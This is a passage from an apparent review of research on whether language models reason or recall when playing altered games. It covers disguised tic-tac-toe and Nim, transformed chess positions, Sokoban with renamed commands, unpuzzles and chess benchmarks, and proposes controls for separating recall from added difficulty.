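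Rada and Lisý acknowledge that the disguises don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall, so they look at cases where models recognise the game less often. They argue that if recall explained the models' play, a model would play worse when it no longer recognised the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 26% of its plus-5 traces and 92% of its number-version traces, but 99.1% of its moves were optimal in both versions.

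This is decent evidence, but Rada and Lisý point out that a model may recognise a game without mentioning it, so the naming rates are lower limits on recognition. A model could also use recall without thinking of tic-tac-toe. For example, it might subtract 5 from every number and remember that 5 belongs to four of the eight winning sets in the magic square, more than any other number.

The river version fits their argument less well. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 named tic-tac-toe least often and played worst, while Gemini 3.1 Pro named it most often and made no mistakes. Recognising the game may have let models use what they remembered, or the models that understood the story better may have been better at both recognising the game and playing it.

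To help separate these explanations, a tester could give one model a single disguise and compare its moves in traces that name the original game with its moves in traces that don't. Rada and Lisý report the naming rate and the share of optimal moves separately, so their results don't show whether the mistakes occur mainly in traces that don't name the game.

One of their results on the ordinary board does suggest recall. GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 games against the perfect program but only 68 against a weaker one. It gave an invalid answer in 8 games against the perfect program and 23 against the weaker one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker program's odd moves led to positions that are rare in training text. The pattern is not general, however, since GPT-5 mini drew 93 games against the weaker program and 84 against the perfect one.

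### Disguised Nim

The same study disguised the version of Nim in which taking the last stone loses. The disguises included the light bulbs, the version in which players add stones, and a story about four characters who flee towards the right edge of a grid. In the story, players move one character at a time, and whoever helps the last one escape loses.

The three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played optimally or nearly so in every version. The adding version caused the largest drops, though these were modest: GPT-OSS fell from 98.0% to 91.7% optimal moves and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 100% to 95.4%. GPT-OSS also wrote less per move in that version than in ordinary Nim, so it may have underestimated the extra subtraction.

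Most models named Nim in about 90% or more of their traces. For the adding version, GPT-5.4 named it in only 76% of its traces and GLM-5.2 in only 71%, but both played almost perfectly.

In tic-tac-toe, a model might remember a good move for a particular position, but in Nim it can remember the binary method, which works for any position. A model that applies this method to Nim disguised as a game with light bulbs is both recalling a procedure and using it to work out a move, so good play in a disguised game isn't enough to tell recall from working out a move.

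### Turning, mirroring and recolouring a chess position

In *Beyond Accuracy* (December 2025), Xidan Song and colleagues asked six models to evaluate a chess position in centipawns, then an equivalent position that looked different. They made most of their roughly 3,000 positions by playing random legal moves from the usual starting position.

Mirroring a position, or rotating one without pawns, should leave the score unchanged. Swapping the colours should change the sign of a score given from White's point of view, so +25 becomes −25. The study used Stockfish to judge accuracy on a separate set of positions taken from real games.

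The table gives the average error in centipawns. For the first three tests, the error is the difference between two scores that should have matched.

| Model (tested 2025) | Mirrored | Colours swapped | Rotated | Difference from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 196 | 199 | 627 | 330 |
| GPT-5.1 | 181 | 217 | 2,531 | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 95 | 368 | 726 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 235 | 254 | 997 | 443 |
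| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 747 | 777 | 855 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 517 | 786 | 1,047 | 736 |

Song and colleagues call GPT-5.1 a "brittle specialist" that has memorised standard positions, because it was accurate on those positions and very inconsistent on rotated boards. But mirroring also moves every piece to a different square, on the other side of the board, so a model that depended on familiar square names should have failed both tests. GPT-5.1, however, was the second most consistent of the six models on mirrored boards.

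The large rotation errors more likely come from how the models score won positions. A model that detects a forced checkmate may give a score in the thousands or tens of thousands. Such scores are probably common on boards without pawns, because these are reached by long random play and are often badly lopsided. If a model scores one version of a position +900 and the other +30,000, both scores show the same side winning, but the difference adds 29,100 to the total error. Comparing Win% would reduce this problem, because both scores convert to close to 100%.

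In the study's own example, White can capture Black's queen with a pawn, and Stockfish rates the position at +871 centipawns. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave +8,500, then −30,000 after the colours were swapped. Song and colleagues describe this as a collapse from victory to defeat, 38,500 centipawns apart. But by their own rule the score should turn negative after a swap, so unless they had already reversed the sign, Gemini picked the right winner both times and the error is 21,500 centipawns.

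Some of the altered positions may not be exact equivalents either. The mirrored boards keep castling rights, with kingside and queenside swapped, but a mirrored king starts on d1, and ordinary chess doesn't allow castling from there. The description of the colour swap also doesn't mention turning the board upside down. Without this step, a white pawn one square from promotion would become a black pawn that hasn't moved yet.

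Another problem with the overall stability ranking is that it includes pairs of positions that differ by a single move, which the selection program kept only if Stockfish rated the two positions well apart. A good evaluator should therefore score them differently, but the ranking treats every difference as an error.

The results show that these models often gave inconsistent scores to equivalent positions, but they are weak evidence that memorisation was the cause. They also concern only how models judge positions, and a model could score equivalent positions differently while still choosing the same move.

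### Larger tic-tac-toe boards

The three unusual games in *TTT-Bench* change the board, and two of them also change what counts as a win. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) used all three alongside ordinary tic-tac-toe.

The *double board* has 15 cells in three rows of five. It consists of two 3×3 boards that share their middle column:

```
A B C J K
D E F L M
G H I N O
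```

Three in a line still wins, but only if all three squares belong to the same board. A, B and C form a winning line, and so do C, J and K. B, C and J are also next to each other, but they don't win because they cross from one board to the other. Someone who knows the usual game could easily count them as a line, so the prompt lists all 15 winning lines.

On the *cube board*, players mark the 12 corners of two cubes joined at a face. They win by marking all four corners of one of 23 rectangles, some of which cut diagonally through the cubes. The *squares board* is a 5×5 grid, where players win by marking the four corners of a small upright square or of a tilted square of any size. Both games change the board and the winning shape at once, so worse play can't be traced to either change alone.

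Sha and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after further training on the games. One trained version learned a single best move for each position, and the other learned all the best moves. They tested every version with and without written reasoning. For each game, they used 200 positions, half from the training set and half new, and collected eight answers per position. They measured how often the model chose a best move and how much its choices varied.

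Written reasoning made the choices less varied in 21 of 24 comparisons. It improved accuracy substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the other three games, it had little effect or lowered accuracy. Sha and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a slight preference for some move and keeps finding support for it while reasoning.

One would expect this if reasoning mostly helped the model retrieve known moves, as Pleiss and colleagues argue for chess. But the larger boards also have more lines to check, and a small model may make too many errors checking them. Qwen3-8B was weak even at the ordinary game. After an automatic search for a better prompt, it still played well below a program that looks ahead only to take an immediate win or block an immediate loss.

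The training results are more relevant to memorisation. Training on one best move per position raised accuracy, especially on positions from the training set, and made the model choose almost the same move every time. Training on all the best moves kept more variety. The researchers trained both versions on the same game they tested, so good play on the double board isn't evidence that a model can adapt its knowledge of ordinary tic-tac-toe.

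The solver searched the whole game for the ordinary, double and cube boards but only four moves ahead on the squares board, so the "best move" it found there may not be the best one possible.

### Sokoban with renamed commands

In Sokoban, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer case of a model repeating what it had learned. For *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,981 examples, each pairing a position with the best next move. All the examples came from 6×6 maps with one box, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right".

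They then renamed the commands and explained each new code in the prompt. In one version, the model had to answer 1 for up, 2 for down, 3 for left and 4 for right. Another used the letters A to D, and a third used the symbols \*, &, 1 and M. In separate tests with the original commands, the researchers tried a 10×10 map, a second box, and both together. The rules of Sokoban stayed the same throughout.

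After the basic training, Qwen solved 98% of the original puzzles and none with renamed commands. To find out why, Lin and colleagues tested it in a "fake environment". They instructed the model in the prompt to use numbers, but the game secretly accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles, so it was ignoring the new code and playing as it had been trained to. Llama did the same, solving 92% of the original puzzles, none with renamed commands and 90% in the fake environment.

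This check is useful for the same reason as the old-rule move rate. The fake environment shows that the model's solutions were still good but used the old words. Without it, the 0% score with renamed commands could mean that the model no longer understood the puzzle.

The researchers also tried other kinds of training. In one, random words replaced the four commands in each example, and the prompt explained what they meant. In another, the examples included reasoning written by a different model, kept only if the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen solved.

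| Training | Original | Renamed commands (three versions) | 10×10 map | Two boxes | 10×10 map, two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands, move only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| Varied commands, move only | 91 | 84–92 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Fixed commands, with reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| Varied commands, with reasoning | 100 | 97–100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |

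Varying the commands nearly removed the problem with new names but did not help with larger maps or extra boxes. Training with reasoning helped with two boxes. New command names therefore test whether the model follows its instructions, while a bigger map with more boxes also requires longer solutions, so a lower score there may reflect added difficulty.

The scores are somewhat optimistic because Lin and colleagues saved several copies of each model during training and reported the one with the best average on these same tests, an average that left out the fake environment. This choice can't explain a difference as large as 0% against 84%, but it makes the smaller gaps less reliable.

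Early in training, the models mostly used the new commands when told to, but they stopped doing so as training went on, so the narrow training caused the failure. A general model is trained on far more varied wording and may not fail in this way, although it too can develop a strong habit when one version of a game appears in its training data much more often than any other.

### Corridors in SokoBench

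In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 120B, all released in 2025, without training them on Sokoban. They kept the game's rules and symbols unchanged and varied the length and direction of the map.

Each map is a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The researchers made corridors of 20 lengths, from 5 to 100, and used each in four orientations, for 80 maps. Each model attempted every map eight times, after seeing one solved example. Solving a corridor takes no clever planning, because the player repeats the same push until the box reaches the goal.

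The models still did much worse once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to counting errors. If a model has a small chance *p* of losing count at each step, its chance of solving a corridor of length *ℓ* is about (1 − *p*)^*ℓ*. With an error rate of 3% per step, it would solve about 47% of corridors of length 25 and 5% of those of length 100.

The scoring made counting matter more than it does in the game. An answer had to match the shortest solution exactly, so one extra push counted as a failure. In the game, the box would already be on the goal, and the extra push would only run into the wall. A model that understood the puzzle but lost count could fail, so the result is weak evidence of whether it was playing towards the goal.

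GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at length 50. Monti and colleagues suspect memorisation but couldn't test this. They turned the corridors to make memorised solutions less useful, and note that this reduces the risk of memorisation affecting the results but doesn't remove it.

The researchers also let GPT-5-mini describe each map in a formal language and pass the description to a planning program, which found the moves. This helped only modestly. The program rejected the model's description seven times in 320 attempts, and the usual mistake was a valid description of the wrong map, often with a corridor of the wrong length. Vertical corridors caused more trouble than horizontal ones, probably because each of their cells is on its own line. The planning program ruled out illegal moves and did all the planning, so most of the remaining errors came from reading the map.

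### Which tests changed the rules

Most of these tests did not change the rules. The table also shows whether the researchers trained the models on the game they tested, apart from any exposure to it in pretraining.

| Test | What changed | Are the rules the same? | Did the researchers train the models on the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim (Rada and Lisý) | Words, symbols and the way moves are described | Yes | No |
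| Equivalent chess positions (Song and colleagues) | Side of the board, colours or direction | Yes, apart from castling on mirrored boards | No |
| Double board (Sha and colleagues) | Number of cells and winning lines | Three in a line still wins, but not every line counts | Yes, except for the base model |
| Cube and squares boards (Sha and colleagues) | Board and winning shape | No | Yes, except for the base model |
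| Renamed Sokoban commands (Lin and colleagues) | Labels for the four moves | Yes | Yes, with the original labels |
| Larger Sokoban maps and extra boxes (Lin and colleagues) | Map | Yes | Yes, on small maps with one box |
| Sokoban corridors (Monti and colleagues) | Length and direction of the map | Yes | No |

Changing the labels could also create a conflict like the one in reversed tic-tac-toe. A tester could tell a general model that "up" now moves the player down and "down" moves it up. A model that ignored the instruction would move the player the wrong way, and the tester could count these errors without needing a fake environment. Lin and colleagues came close to this by accident, since D stood for "right" in their letter code but stands for "down" in the usual Sokoban notation. The tester would also need a version with four unfamiliar words for the directions, to check that the model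 can use a new code at all.

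## Checking that the altered game is not simply harder

A model can do worse on an altered game because it recalls the default game, or because the altered game is harder for any player. Difficulty can rise because the player has more legal moves, fewer acceptable moves, longer solutions to find, or more to keep track of. A solver (an engine or planner that works out best play) can measure all these factors before anyone tests a model.

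| Source of difficulty | What the solver counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More legal moves | Legal moves per position | Tic-tac-toe has 9 opening moves, and 12 with a fourth column |
| Longer solutions | Moves in the shortest solution | The Sokoban map with two boxes takes 4 moves, and 6 if boxes always follow the player |
| Fewer acceptable moves | Share of legal moves that keep the best result still within reach | All 9 tic-tac-toe openings hold the draw, but only the centre does if three in a row loses |
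| More to keep track of | Squares that change per move, or lines to check | Tic-tac-toe has 8 winning lines, and 14 with a fourth column |

The average difficulty of a whole game can differ from the difficulty of the positions in the test. Reversed tic-tac-toe looks much harder at the opening, where a random move is a mistake eight times in nine. But in the conflict position with X on 1 and 2 and O on 4 and 5, X has three acceptable moves out of five under the reversed rule and only one under the usual rule. The same position also requires looking further ahead under the reversed rule. The tester should therefore measure the difficulty of the test positions themselves, and should expect different measures to give conflicting results.

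Models do worse on longer problems with more to keep track of, even when the logic stays the same. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Malek, Ge and colleagues had models count how often given words occur in a paragraph. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct on 100% of problems with one word and a short paragraph, but on 40% with six words and a paragraph about three times as long. OpenAI's o1 fell only from 100% to 95% with the same change, but it scored below 40% on much longer texts. DeepSeek R1 planned a trip through 5 of 10 cities in 90% of cases and a trip through 8 of 20 cities in 5%. Each figure comes from only 20 problems, with five attempts at each, but the drops are too large for the small sample to explain.

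Simple programs can serve as a further yardstick. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* uses several, including a random player, a rule-of-thumb player that imitates human novices and a player that looks about five moves ahead. If a tester runs the last of these on both versions and it loses twice as much in the altered game, the altered game probably needs deeper calculation. The program has read nothing about either version, so recall can't explain its drop. (A rule-of-thumb player is less useful here, because its rules may themselves suit only the default game.)

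### Dividing by the random player's loss

The random-move baseline corrects for part of the difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues used it for their unfamiliar chess positions, and the same calculation works for any two versions of a game:

corrected loss = model's mean loss / random player's mean loss

A corrected loss of 0 means perfect play, and 1 means play no better than random. A tester with a solver doesn't need to simulate the random player, because that player's expected loss in a position is the average loss over all legal moves.

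Here is an invented example.

| | Default game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Model's mean loss | 30 | 240 |
| Random player's mean loss | 120 | 480 |
| Corrected loss | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The model's loss is eight times as high in the altered game as in the default game, but a random player's loss is also four times as high. As a share of the random player's loss, the model's loss doubles, from 25% in the default game to 50% in the altered one.

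The model's loss and the random player's expected loss should each be averaged over all positions before one is divided by the other. Suppose one of 20 legal moves loses 40 centipawns and the other 19 lose nothing. The random player's expected loss is 2 centipawns, so a model that picks the bad move gets a ratio of 20 for that position. A few such positions would dominate an average of ratios.

### Where the correction misleads

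A random player makes obvious blunders that no competent player would consider, so a rule change that adds many of them inflates the baseline. Suppose the altered game keeps 20 ordinary moves with an average loss of 120 and adds 5 moves that lose the king at once, for a loss of 1,000 each. The random player's mean loss rises from 120 to 296. If a model avoids all five but its mean loss rises from 30 in the default game to 60, its corrected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so the correction makes its play look better when it has become worse.

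The correction also doesn't account for how far ahead a player must calculate. The only good move might be a simple capture in one position and the start of a six-move combination in another. A random player can be equally likely to choose the good move in both, giving them the same random baseline, but the second will be much harder for a model. The twofold drop in the invented example could therefore still be entirely due to difficulty.

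Illegal moves cause a different problem, because Pleiss and colleagues computed the ratio from legal moves only. A model that makes many illegal moves therefore gets a ratio based on few positions, possibly the easier ones. GPT-3.5 made a legal move in 21 of the 500 scattered positions (4.2%). The tester should at least compute the random player's loss on the positions where the model made a legal move.

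### The same position under both rules

A tester can use each position twice, once under each set of rules, rather than correct for differences between positions. Co and Konuganti did this with atomic chess. The amount of calculation may still differ between the two sets of rules, so the tester should use the solver to select positions where the altered rules leave at least as many acceptable moves as the default rules and require no deeper search.

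This design also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a model is given the same 100 positions under both rules, in separate conversations. It finds an acceptable move under both rules in 70 positions, only under the default rules in 20, only under the altered rules in 4, and under neither in 6. Its scores are 90% and 74%. Only the 24 positions where the outcomes differ are evidence about which version is harder for the model. If the rules made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur about once in 650 tests.

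### Altered versions that are easier than the original

If a model does worse on an altered version that is easier, added difficulty can't be the reason. Malek and colleagues built such a test from 97 logic puzzles common on the internet. They edited the text of each as little as possible to make the answer obvious, and called the edited versions "unpuzzles".

One of the puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof takes some insight. Every meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which changes all three remainders after division by 3 in the same way. The remainders start out different (1, 0 and 2) and stay different, so two colours can never both reach zero. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13,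 so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which leaves every chameleon maroon.

The researchers also made reworded versions of 64 of the unpuzzles, keeping the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who change teams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

| Model (tested 2025) | Famous puzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (64) | Reworded unpuzzle (64) |
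|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |

All ten models that took the full set did worse on the easier questions, by 13 points for o3 and up to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The paper's text gives smaller gaps, from 9 to 54 points, which don't match its table of results.) Four human annotators found material from the original puzzles in 34 to 80 of each model's 97 answers. Between 14 and 40 answers per model were wrong and nearly identical to the famous solution. This count serves the same purpose as the old-rule move rate in a game.

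Every model did better on the reworded unpuzzles than on the original versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. Malek and colleagues take this as evidence that the wording of the famous puzzle caused the failures. For o3 and R1 the gain is three or four questions, which could be chance, but for GPT-4o it is about twelve.

For most models, rewording the unpuzzles recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On the 64 questions, o1 scored 77% on the famous puzzles, 50% on the unpuzzles and 59% on the reworded unpuzzles. It may still have recognised the original puzzles after rewording, such as when chameleons became football fans. The questions may also have been less obvious than the researchers intended, and nobody tested them on people. A model may also have mistaken the edit for a typing error and answered the puzzle it thought the user meant, which would be a fairly sensible kind of recall.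 The effect may be fading in stronger models, since o3 scored about as well on the unpuzzles (75%) as on the original puzzles (73%).

It is easy to alter a game without making it harder. In a well-known take-away game, there are 21 stones, players remove one, two or three per turn, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The winning first move is to take one, which leaves a multiple of four. If players may instead remove as many stones as they like, the first player can win immediately by taking all 21. A model that still takes one stone loses to an opponent who takes the other 20, and the difficulty of the game can't explain that mistake. However, the share of first moves that win falls from one in three to one in 21, so a tester who used only that measure would wrongly conclude that the altered game was harder.

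### The dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers have already had this argument in detail over letter-string analogies, such as "a b c d becomes a b c e, so what does i j k l become?", which most people answer with i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, and they took this as evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy.

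Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in training. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt and used steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 got under 10% right on four of the six problem types. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet. When they showed Webb the early results, he objected that people would also find the new problems much harder. Hodel and West then tested 121 students, whose scores stayed about as high as on the original problems.

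Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. Changing the alphabet hardly affected people's scores but lowered the models' scores, especially with symbols. On harder problems, both people and models did badly, and the contrast between them mostly disappeared.

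Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argue in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that a shuffled alphabet also requires counting. The solver has to work out each letter's position in the new order, and language models are bad at counting items in a list. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time. They then let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it what to use the code for. It used code to look up the letters' positions and was about as accurate as the human participants. It got 21.7% right without the code tool, and 22.5% when it had the tool but was told not to use it. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing helped a little but left it well below people.

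The comparison between GPT-4 with and without code isn't perfectly controlled. According to the 2024 preprint, Webb and colleagues let the version with code write at length and asked again when it refused to answer, whereas the version without code could give only the answer. They also gave the version with code 120 problems and the version without it 600. But the control run with the tool switched off makes it unlikely that anything other than the code explains such a large gain. The preprint also reports that people did worse with steps of two letters than with steps of one, which fits Webb's objection better than Hodel and West's results do.

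Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the task needs counting, because a person can solve a problem like the one above by seeing that the last letter was replaced by its successor, without knowing either letter's position in the alphabet. Their own comprehension check partly supports them. When they asked GPT-4 which letter came next in an altered alphabet, it was always right, and it named the previous letter correctly at least 97% of the time. So GPT-4 could find a letter's neighbour but not measure the distance between two letters, and the two sides disagree about which of these the analogy problems require. People can solve the problems either way, but GPT-4 may well have no reliable way except the one that needs counting.

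Webb's result is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4 failed because it couldn't find the pattern, but it is weaker evidence against recall. The code turned the letters into numbers, which gave GPT-4 a familiar kind of problem, something like "5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9". Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. The number version of tic-tac-toe raises the same difficulty.

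Counting also can't explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found. In a different task, people and models filled in the missing entry of a 3×3 grid of digits. When the gap was no longer always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. Moving the gap adds no counting, but it may add some other demand, since a model that writes text from left to right can fill a gap at the end just by continuing. In tests with picture puzzles, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) similarly attributes models' poor scores mainly to trouble seeing the pictures.

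### People on unfamiliar positions

Human scores show whether an alteration makes a task harder for people who understand it, but not whether it makes the task harder for language models in particular, as the argument about counting illustrates.

Chess players also depend on familiar patterns. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a position and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Experts were far better than novices at positions from real games, but no better when the pieces stood on random squares. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) summarises this work and the research that followed. Later experiments found a very small advantage for experts on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance. By one estimate, experts know about 300,000 such groups.

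So an expert who really understands chess can still do much worse on strange positions. Pleiss and colleagues' scattered boards resemble Chase and Simon's random boards, but remembering a position is a different task from finding a move in it. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes research suggesting that expertise depends on more than patterns. Players who know an idea such as the "bad bishop", a bishop stuck behind its own pawns, can make sense of positions they have never seen.

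Reingold and Sheridan's own experiment is close to a disguised game. They recruited 18 experts, with an average rating of 2231, and 24 novices who knew the rules but had never played a rated tournament. Each player saw six small boards, each with a king and two possible attackers, and had to find the one where both attackers gave check. The pieces appeared as the usual chess symbols half of the time and as letters, such as B for bishop, the other half.

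| | Symbols | Letters | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds | 31% |
| Novices | 4.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 12% |

The unfamiliar notation slowed the experts more than the novices, so part of the experts' skill was tied to how the pieces looked. But both groups chose the wrong board less than 1% of the time in either notation. When people can take as long as they need, unfamiliarity makes them slower rather than less accurate. The models in the disguised tic-tac-toe games likewise wrote more per move in the river version, and several of them kept their accuracy. When a model has to answer at once, the added difficulty can only show up as mistakes, so a fair comparison would also limit the time that people get, or record how long they take.

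For most altered games, no such comparison exists. The experiments with scattered chess positions, atomic chess and disguised tic-tac-toe compared models with engines, a random player or their own scores on the default game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) comes closer. It studies how novices play and judge 121 new grid games, including some where the first player to get several in a row loses, and estimates the result of best play for 78 of them. But it was designed to explain how people approach a new game. To judge a model's drop in performance, a tester would need people's moves in the same positions under the usual and the altered rules, from players about as good as the model at the default game.

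If such players also doubled their corrected loss in atomic chess, the model's doubled loss would be unremarkable. It could still come from recall, though, because people also rely on familiar patterns. Reingold and Sheridan cite experiments on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar chess pattern keeps a player from seeing a better move. Human play shows how large a drop is normal, but measuring how much of the drop comes from habit requires the old-rule move rate for both people and models.

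## Finding where the model goes wrong: rules, board, calculation or choice

If a model plays an altered game worse and added difficulty can't explain it, the model may be misunderstanding the new rule, losing track of the pieces, mistaking which moves are legal, failing to foresee what a move leads to, or choosing badly. A tester can check for each of these with separate questions about the same positions the model has to play. The examples in this table come from atomic chess.

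| Step | Test question | Answer that fits ordinary chess instead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the rule | Can a king capture a piece next to it? | Yes |
| Hold the board | Which piece is on f6? | (Same answer in both games) |
| List legal moves | An undefended white queen is next to Black's king. Where can the king go? | The list includes taking the queen |
| Foresee the next board | What is the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6 3. Nxe5? | White has a knight on e5 |
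| Spot a loss in one move | White's knight on g5 attacks f7, and Black's king is on e8. If Black pushes the a-pawn, does White win at once? | No, the king can take the knight |
| Choose | What is your move? | The best move in ordinary chess |

Wrong answers are often as useful as the score because they can show which rule a model got wrong. In the next-board question, the capture on e5 also removes White's capturing knight and the black knight on f6, but White's pawn on e4 survives because explosions don't remove neighbouring pawns. A model that leaves a knight on e5 has applied the ordinary capture rule, while one that removes the pawn on e4 has applied the explosion rule without its exception for pawns.

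The tester should put each question in a new conversation, because asking about explosions just before the move would remind the model of the rule. Asking the same questions about the default game gives a baseline. Wu and colleagues' comprehension check covered only the board, asking where the knights and bishops start.

*ChessArena* (2025), a set of chess tests for language models, asks a model to name the piece on a given square and list all its legal moves. It then scores precision (the share of listed moves that are legal) and recall (the share of legal moves that the model listed). If a knight has eight legal moves and a model lists six moves, five of them legal, its precision is 83% and its recall 63%. Under a stricter rule that the whole list must match, the answer would score zero. Precision matters more for avoiding illegal moves, but low recall can mean that the model never considers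 the best move.

### Models that pass one step and fail another

The December 2025 paper *LLM CHESS* provides good evidence from ordinary chess that a model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. More than 50 models played Black, usually for 30 games each, against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the current board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It received no record of earlier moves. A model lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or used up ten exchanges without moving, and a game that reached 100 moves a side was a draw.

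Here is how the games ended, in percent, for four of the models and for the averages of two groups:

| Model (tested 2025) | Won by checkmate | Drew | Lost by invalid answers | Lost by checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 3.3 | 90.0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0 | 96.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 0 |
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 45.4 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 0 |
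| Average of 29 other models | 0.7 | 24.6 | 71.9 | 2.8 |

GPT-4o never lost a game through invalid answers, but it won only one of 30 against an opponent with no plan. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200. It could pick legal moves from a list without making progress towards checkmate. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, failed to give a valid answer in 18 games but won 7 of the 12 it finished.

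The researchers also paired reasoning models that had R1's problem with GPT-4.1 mini, which was weak at chess but followed the format reliably. The reasoning models suggested moves, and GPT-4.1 mini gave the final answer. Every game then reached a proper end, and the win rate was well above that of the reasoning models alone.

The strongest models then played a chess engine, Komodo's Dragon 1, at settings with known approximate ratings. The best of them, o3 at low effort, had an estimated rating of 758, compared with an average of about 611 for players on chess.com. It scored 71.9% against the setting rated 750 and 3.0% against the one rated 1375. The 758 estimate is rough, because the score against the 750 setting alone would imply a rating above 900 by the usual formula.

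Removing the list of legal moves hurt Grok 3 Mini much more than o4-mini. Against the random opponent, with both models at low effort, Grok fell from 63.3% to 36.7% of the possible points and o4-mini from 95.0% to 86.7%. The paper's main text reports a gain for o4-mini because it compares the result with the standard set-up, where o4-mini scored 73.3%. The runs without a list gave the board in FEN, so the proper baseline is the FEN runs with a list, as the appendix explains. Over 30 games, Grok lost eight points, which is at the edge of what chance could produce, and o4-mini lost two and a half, well within that range.

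The interface also affected the score. When the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to name a move, o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. A tester who wants to study how a model chooses moves should therefore use the simplest format for both versions of the game.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested the steps with 3,500 separate questions instead of full games. GPT-5 with reasoning correctly answered 97% of the questions on rules and board states, which included listing legal moves and working out the board after up to 15 half-moves. It scored 40% on judging how far ahead one side was, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. It evidently read boards much better than it evaluated them. However, these positions came from ordinary online play, and Pleiss and colleagues found that models play legal moves less reliably on unfamiliar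 boards.

When Wen and colleagues added a list of every piece's position to the prompt, overall scores rose significantly. A tester can do the same at any step by supplying the correct answer and checking whether the model's move improves. This gives better evidence than a quiz score, because a model may answer a question correctly and still not use that knowledge when choosing a move.

### How well current models play ordinary chess

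A test for recall needs a model that plays the default game better than chance, since otherwise there is no skill for the alteration to disturb. The most recent ratings come from an independent project, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. It pits models against one another and against programs with known ratings, and fixes the random player at 400. The models get no list of legal moves, and a second illegal move loses the game. These were some of the ratings on 15 November 2026:

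| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, medium | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
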